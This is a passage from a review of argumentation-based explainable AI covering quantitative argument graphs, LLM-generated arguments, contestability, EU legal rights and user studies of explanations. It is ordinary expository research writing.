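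One can reply that a decision should be judged by its stated grounds, not by how someone came to think of them. On this view, the decision comes from the graph, and the language model only offers suggestions for people to check. This is reasonable for the arguments, which are statements a reader can assess, but less convincing for a base score of 0.85, because the model gives no grounds for it.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the method that illustrates the problem. It fixes the claim's base score at 0.5, allows any number of arguments on each side, and adds a third verdict, "uncertain", for strengths between 1/3 and 2/3. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, a separate scorer can be trained by comparing the claim's final strength with the correct verdict and adjusting the arguments' base scores to reduce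 the error.

They tested the method with the model Qwen3-8B on 750 claims, split equally among the three verdicts, and on 1,746 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. They also checked how well the base scores agreed with an expected ranking of arguments by quality, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | 750 claims: accuracy | AVeriTeC: balanced accuracy | Agreement with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
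| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% | – |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 65.9% | 44.6% | – |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement | 59.2% | 48.5% | – |
| Arguments, all base scores 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% | – |
| Arguments, untrained scorer | 58.5% | 40.6% | 0.878 |
| Arguments, scorer trained on verdicts | 67.7% | 46.0% | 0.709 |
| Arguments, scorer also trained on rankings and paraphrases | 58.4% | 46.6% | 0.921 |

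Training on verdicts made the method more accurate than any of the direct answers on the first dataset, but it also made the scores a worse guide to the quality of the arguments. Adding the rankings and paraphrases to the training reversed both effects on that dataset, though not on AVeriTeC. The scorer receives the claim along with each argument, so it could learn to predict whether the claim is true and then give high scores to the arguments that support its prediction. The results do not prove that this happens, but the calculation would be just as transparent if it did. Freedman and colleagues accurately call their guarantee "procedural faithfulness", since it covers the procedure and not the origin of the scores.

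Finding out why the model produced a score requires looking inside it, but the exact translation of neural networks into QBAFs does not extend to transformers. Barez and colleagues suggest building models that are easier to inspect, for example by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. These models currently have to be much larger than ordinary ones to perform as well.

### Contesting a decision

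Contestability is the ability of a person to challenge the grounds of a decision and have it recomputed. Recourse changes the person's situation but not the grounds. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. Recourse for a flagged family might have meant giving up a nationality. To contest the decision, the family would instead object that nationality is not evidence of fraud. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that advice on recourse does not account for the possibility that the decision was wrong, for instance because of incorrect data.

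Suppose a lender uses a QBAF to assess the claim "this applicant will repay", with a base score of 0.5. "Has worked for years" supports the claim with a base score of 0.7. "Career breaks show unstable employment" attacks it with a base score of 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, the claim's strength is

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4,

so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant points out that the breaks were parental leave. If a reviewer accepts the objection and lowers the attacking argument to 0.5, the strength becomes

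0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.6,

and the lender approves the loan. Nothing about the applicant has changed. Freedman and colleagues report a similar correction to a graph from Mixtral. A user found a fallacy in the argument against a true claim and lowered its base score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict from "false" to "true".

The reviewer could also leave the score alone and add the argument "the breaks were parental leave" as an attack on the objection. If the new argument had a base score of 0.5, it would reduce the objection's strength to 0.45 and raise the claim's to 0.625. This keeps a record of why the decision changed. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A system recommends a drug because the symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. When a physician adds that the patient has a contraindication,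 the system recalculates the graph and may then recommend avoiding the drug.

Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim, and raising the base score of an argument on the other side never strengthens it. The same holds for adding arguments. The proof covers graphs in which each argument has exactly one path to the claim, as in all their examples. A user who objects to a chain of thought has no such guarantee, because the model's answer may stay the same after a good objection or change after a bad one.

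But the change may have no effect. If the loan graph also contained the objection "the payslips are forged" with a strength of 1, the combined attack would be 1 regardless of the score for career breaks, and the claim would stay at 0.35. The 2024 paper reports that such changes always have some effect under quadratic energy semantics. However, no semantics determines whether an objection is justified. The formula would give the same result if the applicant had lied about the parental leave.

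### Corrections that carry over to later cases

An argumentative language model builds a new graph for each claim, so correcting one graph does not prevent the same mistake in the next. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, call this local contestability. Under global contestability, a correction for one case can improve decisions about others.

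The ArgEval system builds its argument graphs before it receives any cases. A language model reads policy documents, lists the possible decisions, and writes a general graph for each one, with a condition attached to every argument, such as "the patient is over 70". When a case arrives, the model extracts the relevant facts from its description. The system then deletes every argument whose condition the case does not meet, along with the arguments beneath it, and DF-QuAD calculates a score for each decision. Correcting a general graph changes the result for every later case that meets the same conditions.

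Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The system built graphs for nine treatments from four clinical guidelines. The test used 360 fictional patients, one for each combination of four ages, three genetic test results, five levels of general functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. An oncologist helped write and check the rules that labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, which gave 3,240 labels.

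The comparison included the same language models without argumentation and a version of the 2024 method that builds new graphs for each patient. The table gives the share of scores that matched the labels and the number of tokens the models wrote. Ranges cover the different settings of each method.

| | Language model alone | New graphs per patient | ArgEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b: matches | 87.8% | 84.3–86.8% | 44.3–84.9% |
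| gpt-oss-20b: tokens written | 6.6 million | 19.9–22.7 million | 0.6–2.3 million |
| Qwen3-30B: matches | 86.3% | 82.2–86.2% | 62.8–88.2% |
| Qwen3-30B: tokens written | 5.4 million | 21.7–25.8 million | 0.6–1.7 million |

ArgEval is much cheaper, and its best setting has the highest match rate in the table. But its results vary so much between settings that a hospital would need labelled cases to choose one. The settings in which the model estimated a base score for the treatment itself did worst. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high general score may still be wrong for a particular patient.

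To test global contestability, they took a middling setting with gpt-oss-20b and corrected the results for one patient. The system had ranked a high dose of radiotherapy and surgery above a more suitable drug. They slightly raised the base scores of the arguments against the high dose and lowered those of the arguments for it. They also clarified the descriptions of two facts so that the model would treat a tumour in the thalamus as ruling out surgery. The match rate over all 360 patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, or by about 250 labels. This was the best result with gpt-oss-20b, but only about three labels better than the language model alone.

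The correction clearly carried over, but the data made a large effect likely. A third of the fictional patients have a tumour in the thalamus, so many of them needed the same correction. The scoring is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If these ranges include their endpoints, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. The corrected score for the high dose was just below 0.5. A separate measure of how well each method ranked the treatments is less affected by this problem and also improved, from 0.965 to 0.978.

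The experiment lacks an important comparison between correcting a graph and correcting a prompt. Someone could add "do not recommend surgery for tumours in the thalamus" to the standing instructions of an ordinary language model, and this correction would apply to later patients too. Dejl and colleagues do not count such models as globally contestable, because their definition requires a mechanism that people can faithfully interpret. That distinction is fair, but the experiment does not show that correcting a graph works better. A mistaken correction would also carry over to every later patient who meets its conditions.

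### The legal right to contest

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Where it allows them, Article 22(3) gives the person affected the right to human intervention and "to contest the decision". Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Prajescu and Confalonieri read these provisions together as an implicit right to explanation, since people cannot easily challenge a decision they do not understand. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds an explicit right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

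None of these provisions requires an argument graph. Prajescu and Confalonieri favour argumentation because legal reasoning consists of rules with exceptions, competing precedents and conflicts between values, which makes argumentation a natural format for lawyers. They acknowledge that researchers still have to test it in courts.

Leofante and colleagues argue that a contestable system has to explain its decisions, accept grounds for an objection, revise itself when the objection succeeds, and interact with the person throughout. A person may object to the output, to the reasoning behind it or to the model as a whole. A list of feature scores can support an objection to the output but often not one to the reasoning. In their example, a lender refuses loans to applicants without continuous employment, and its rules count any career break as an interruption. An applicant who sees a score for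 "career breaks" learns only that the breaks counted against them. The rules show that the lender makes no exception for parental leave, which is what the applicant needs to challenge. Leofante and colleagues point out that argumentation researchers have already developed methods for explanation, revision and dialogue, so one formalism could cover the whole process.

This is a good case that argumentation is suitable, but their paper's title claims that contestable AI needs it. Their example works without an argument graph. The model has three ordinary rules, and the lender can correct it by adding an exception to one. They also concede that formal verification could check whether a system behaves correctly and logic-based explanations could ensure faithfulness.

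Together, these concessions suggest that the strongest alternative is a decision model made of explicit rules, with sufficient reasons as its explanations. Unlike an argumentative language model, it would not depend on scores that nobody can explain. The applicant could see which facts guaranteed the refusal and object to the rule responsible. If the lender then added an exception for parental leave, it could use formal verification to prove that the change does not cause anyone else to be refused.

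The alternative is harder to use when nobody can write the rules in advance, as with most factual claims or a free-text account of someone's circumstances. A language model can find relevant arguments in such material, and a graph lets people correct them one at a time. But someone still has to choose the base scores. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which also uses QBAFs, notes that the framework does not determine these scores and that the resulting strengths are not calibrated probabilities. In the loan example, the applicant gets the loan if the reviewer lowers the score of the objection about career breaks to 0.69, but not if it is lowered only to 0.71. The reviewer can explain why parental leave is not a sign of unstable employment, but would struggle to justify choosing one of these scores over the other.

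## Evidence from users and from practice

Researchers often recommend argumentation for explaining AI because people already reason and explain by argument. Rago cites one work that treats all human reasoning as argumentative, and another that treats most statements in explanations as argumentative. Bengel and colleagues (2025) cite three earlier works to support the view that argumentation is well suited to producing explanations people can understand. But the recommendation also assumes that people prefer explanations in the form they use themselves, and that formal argument graphs have that form.

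### How doctors explain a diagnosis

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians to diagnose ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The physicians had to choose between an epileptic seizure, fainting and a psychogenic seizure. They explained each diagnosis in their own words, then rated three explanations based on a Bayesian network:

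- The attribution named two features that pointed to the diagnosis.
- The counterfactual described features that would have led to each of the other two diagnoses.
- The exclusion gave features that ruled out each of the other two diagnoses.

When the physicians gave their own explanations, they most often said the case was typical of the diagnosis, which is more like citing a past case than answering an objection. They also often ruled out the alternatives, which is closer to argumentation. Yet they rated explanations that ruled out alternatives no better than counterfactuals, and found attributions easier to understand and more plausible than either. Most would not have used any of the three kinds of explanation with a colleague. They objected that they knew nothing about the system's reliability and that it gave the same kinds of explanation for every case.

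This is only weak evidence against the idea that people prefer explanations in the form they use themselves. The exclusions and counterfactuals named up to four features and the attributions only two, so the physicians may simply have preferred shorter explanations. When LIME picked a feature that medical experts had not listed as relevant to the diagnosis, Liedeker and colleagues replaced it in the attribution with one from the experts' list, which makes an attribution more plausible but less faithful to the model. They also worded all three kinds of explanation as arguments, so the study does not compare argumentation with another method.

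### Whether a defended argument recovers

In the timetable chain, argument c attacks b, and b attacks a. The principle that a becomes acceptable again when c defeats b is called reinstatement. An explanation that relies on this principle works only if readers agree with it.

*Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) tested reinstatement with everyday examples. In one, the first argument is that Mary does not limit her phone use, so she has a large bill. The objection is that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit it, and the reply is that she is a singer, so she has no such disorder. Replies of this kind only partly restored confidence in the first argument. The h-categoriser fits this result better than the grounded extension does, because it rates the first argument as weaker than the reply,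 while the grounded extension accepts both equally.

Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, found much less agreement with the theory. They recruited 1,048 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, and showed some of them this chain:

- a: It is not going to rain today.
- b: Look at all these clouds, so it will rain.
- c: Those clouds are cumulus, so they do not produce rain.

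The others read a similar chain about natural and laboratory-made water. Participants rated each argument's strength from 1 to 5. The theory requires c to be at least as strong as a, and a to be stronger than b. In each group, between 10.3% and 16.5% of participants gave such ratings, and seeing a drawing of the graph made no significant difference. Random ratings would meet the requirement 16% of the time, because 20 of the 125 possible combinations do.

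However, between 44.4% and 69.8% of each group rated the unattacked argument above both others. Random ratings would do this 24% of the time, so the participants were not answering at random. The wording may explain part of the result. In the rain example, argument a gives no reason, so people could call it weak and still conclude that it will not rain. Asking them whether they expected rain would have been a better test.

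Cramer and Guillaume found closer agreement with the theory. They used twelve graphs of three to eight arguments and showed participants both the text and a drawing. The grounded extension and CF2, another rule for accepting arguments, best predicted people's judgements. Rahwan and colleagues' results favour preferred extensions. In one of their examples, "Cody is a rabbit" and "Cody is a cat" both attack the claim that Cody is a bird, and each other. The grounded extension is then empty, but people restored the original argument about as much as they did after a single reply. A reader may therefore apply a different rule from the one used to produce the explanation.

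### What drawing the graph changes

Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, gave 98 master's students 16 sets of short arguments and asked them to rate each argument's strength from 1 to 4. Of these students, 57 saw the text and a drawing of the attacks, and 41 saw only the text. The table shows how often their ratings agreed with five principles.

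| Principle | What it requires | Text only | Text and drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding unconnected arguments leaves the ranking unchanged | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity between tasks | Graphs with the same structure get the same ranking | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| Anonymity within tasks | Arguments in matching positions are equally strong | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Void precedence | An unattacked argument is stronger than an attacked one | 47.3% | 73.0% |
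| Maximality | An unattacked argument has the highest possible strength | 38.8% | 57.2% |

The text-only group is a proper control for the effect of the drawing, but the study included no rival explanation method and no AI system to explain. Agreement with the principles also doesn't establish understanding. Anonymity requires people to ignore the content of the arguments, so someone who looked only at the arrows would satisfy it perfectly. One unattacked argument was that the tennis players' association should give young players more money. A student who disagreed had good reason not to rate it "very strong", but a lower rating violates maximality.

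*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) reports this experiment and a second one that partly replicated it. The drawing again improved agreement with the original principles but not with new ones, which included reinstatement. A short tutorial helped with several principles. Participants' idea of defence seemed to differ from the researchers', which suggests poor wording was not the only problem in the rain example.

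People agree better with the theory about which arguments belong in an explanation. In *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, Scheffers, Bex and Borg (2024) asked participants which arguments in a graph would explain another argument in it, and compared the choices with two definitions that require a path of attacks between an explanation and its topic. Such a requirement excludes London's public transport from the explanation for choosing a student hall. Both definitions were psychologically plausible. But participants could choose only from the graph, and the study included no other kind of explanation, so it does not show that they would want a graph.

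### Film recommendations as text, table or conversation

Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues built a film recommender that can present its arguments as text, a table or a conversation (*Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations*, 2021). Users generally preferred more information, but their tastes varied. In a later summary, Rago reports that users understood and trusted the system more after an explanation in any of the three formats.

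A preliminary study by Rago and colleagues (2020) used the same three formats. A user might read in a text that the system predicted they would like *Breakfast at Tiffany's* because of its actors, since it had inferred from their rating of *My Fair Lady* that they liked Audrey Hepburn. A user who disliked Hepburn could tell the system, which would then change its predictions.

In one study, 51 of the 75 people recruited online disagreed with a prediction and saw explanations in two formats. Before and after the first explanation, participants chose from nine descriptions of how the system worked. Significantly more chose the correct one afterwards, with little difference between formats. Trust also rose, although people did not feel they understood the system better.

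Like the user study of DARX graphs, this study did not compare its explanations with another kind, and it also had no group without an explanation. The correct description mentioned similar users and aspects of films, such as actors, and the explanations could mention these too. A plain list of the same facts might therefore have worked just as well.

The participants slightly preferred the table to the text, and the text to the conversation. Only 19 people compared text with conversation, and some said they wanted all the information at once. Even so, the result does not support the idea that people prefer conversational explanations because they explain things to one another in conversation.

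### Accuracy, satisfaction and trust

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, show why a study should test what people have learned as well as what they like. Their 127 participants predicted whether an app would judge a person to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. In the first 40 cases, participants saw the app's answer after each prediction, together with one of these texts:

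- Counterfactual: if John had drunk 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under the limit.
- Causal: John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- Control: John is over the limit.

They then predicted 40 new cases without any feedback. The table gives accuracy over both phases.

| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
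| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People trusted the counterfactuals much more than the causal explanations, but the counterfactuals did not make their predictions significantly more accurate than the causal explanations did. Compared with the control group, the counterfactuals improved accuracy by fewer than four correct answers in 80. Measuring only satisfaction and trust would have greatly exaggerated the advantage of counterfactuals.

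The texts also differ in content. The counterfactual states how many units would have kept John under the limit, while the causal explanation only repeats a fact from his record. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra number rather than the counterfactual form.

More recent studies do not settle which form of explanation is best. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judged loan applications with the help of feature-based, rule-based, example-based or counterfactual explanations. They understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. Twelve participants found the rules useful, but twelve said the reasoning behind them was missing. An argument graph could supply that reasoning if someone had recorded it.

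*From Facts to Foils* (2025) compares people's preferences for causal and counterfactual explanations in a smart home, and *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares different kinds of counterfactual explanation. Neither study compares these methods with argument graphs. User studies of these other methods are also scarce. Warren and colleagues cite a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user testing.

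### The field's own assessment

In 2025, four researchers who work on argumentation-based explanation published a frank assessment of their field. Kampik, Rago and colleagues, in *Can We Move Argumentative XAI into the Research & Innovation Mainstream?*, list four limitations:

- The field has no major success in commercial products, public services or other sciences.
- There are few user studies. Researchers often prove mathematical properties, such as that an explanation is minimal, without checking whether users want them.
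- Most software consists of prototypes and research scripts that outsiders find hard to reuse.
- The work has little relevance outside the argumentation community, and its reviewers are usually already convinced of its value.

They recommend working with psychologists and experts in other fields, using more realistic data and building better software. A more basic reason for the lack of applications is that few organisations use software that decides by argumentation, so there are few systems for which argumentation would give an intrinsic explanation. Researchers must either persuade organisations to adopt a new way of making decisions or explain the models those organisations already use, in which case the explanations may not be faithful to the models.

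### The Dutch police system

The main applied example is the Dutch police system for reports of online fraud, which the webshop example is based on. Its explanations are intrinsic because it derives its conclusions from the arguments.

Kampik and colleagues also cite a method that explains such conclusions to police experts so the experts can check them. In the webshop example, an expert might think a recently withdrawn trade registration should still count in a shop's favour. The expert could object to that one exception and leave the other rules alone.

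Police work suits argumentation because people write the rules and can say when an exception applies. This makes the system a good model for similar administrative decisions, but it isn't evidence that argument graphs help people understand neural networks. It also doesn't show that arguments explain better than other methods. Testing that would require giving some officers the arguments and others a plain list of the rules and facts behind the same conclusions. Kampik and colleagues mention the system and still conclude that the field has no major real-world success.

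### A fair comparison

None of these studies gives people an argument graph and a rival explanation of the same decision, then tests what they have learned. A fair comparison would use the same model and the same decisions for everyone and vary only the explanation. For the loan applicant with an income, savings and a guarantor, different groups could see:

- only the decision;
- a sufficient reason, "income and savings guarantee approval";
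- the same facts in a short text with the objections they answer, "there is no income" and "nothing backs the loan";
- a graph of those objections and replies.

The objections are useful if people learn more from the text that includes them than from the sufficient reason, and the drawing is useful if people learn more from the graph than from that text. Other groups could receive SHAP scores or a counterfactual. These contain different information, so researchers should at least match them for length and reading time. Every group should also get an equally long tutorial, since even brief instruction can change the results.

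Three tests would then measure what people can do with the explanations:

- **Prediction:** Participants predict decisions about new applicants without seeing any explanations. The cases must be able to expose misunderstandings. Someone who thinks that income is enough will be right about seven of the eight possible applicants, so the test needs many applicants who have only an income.
- **Error detection:** Some of the decisions are wrong, for example because the lender's records omit a guarantor. Researchers count the errors that participants find and the correct decisions that they reject, since an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything is no help.
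- **Correction:** Participants try to fix the system, and researchers count how many later decisions improve and how many get worse. People with a graph could edit its arguments, so the other groups need an equally easy way to make changes, such as editing the rule. Otherwise the test would compare editing tools and not explanations.

Trust is still worth measuring, but separately for correct and incorrect decisions. A good explanation should raise trust in the correct ones and lower it in the incorrect ones.

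Such a study would have to be large. Warren and colleagues found that accuracy differed by only 2.2 percentage points between counterfactual and causal explanations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, a study would need roughly 230 people in each group, more than five times as many as theirs had.
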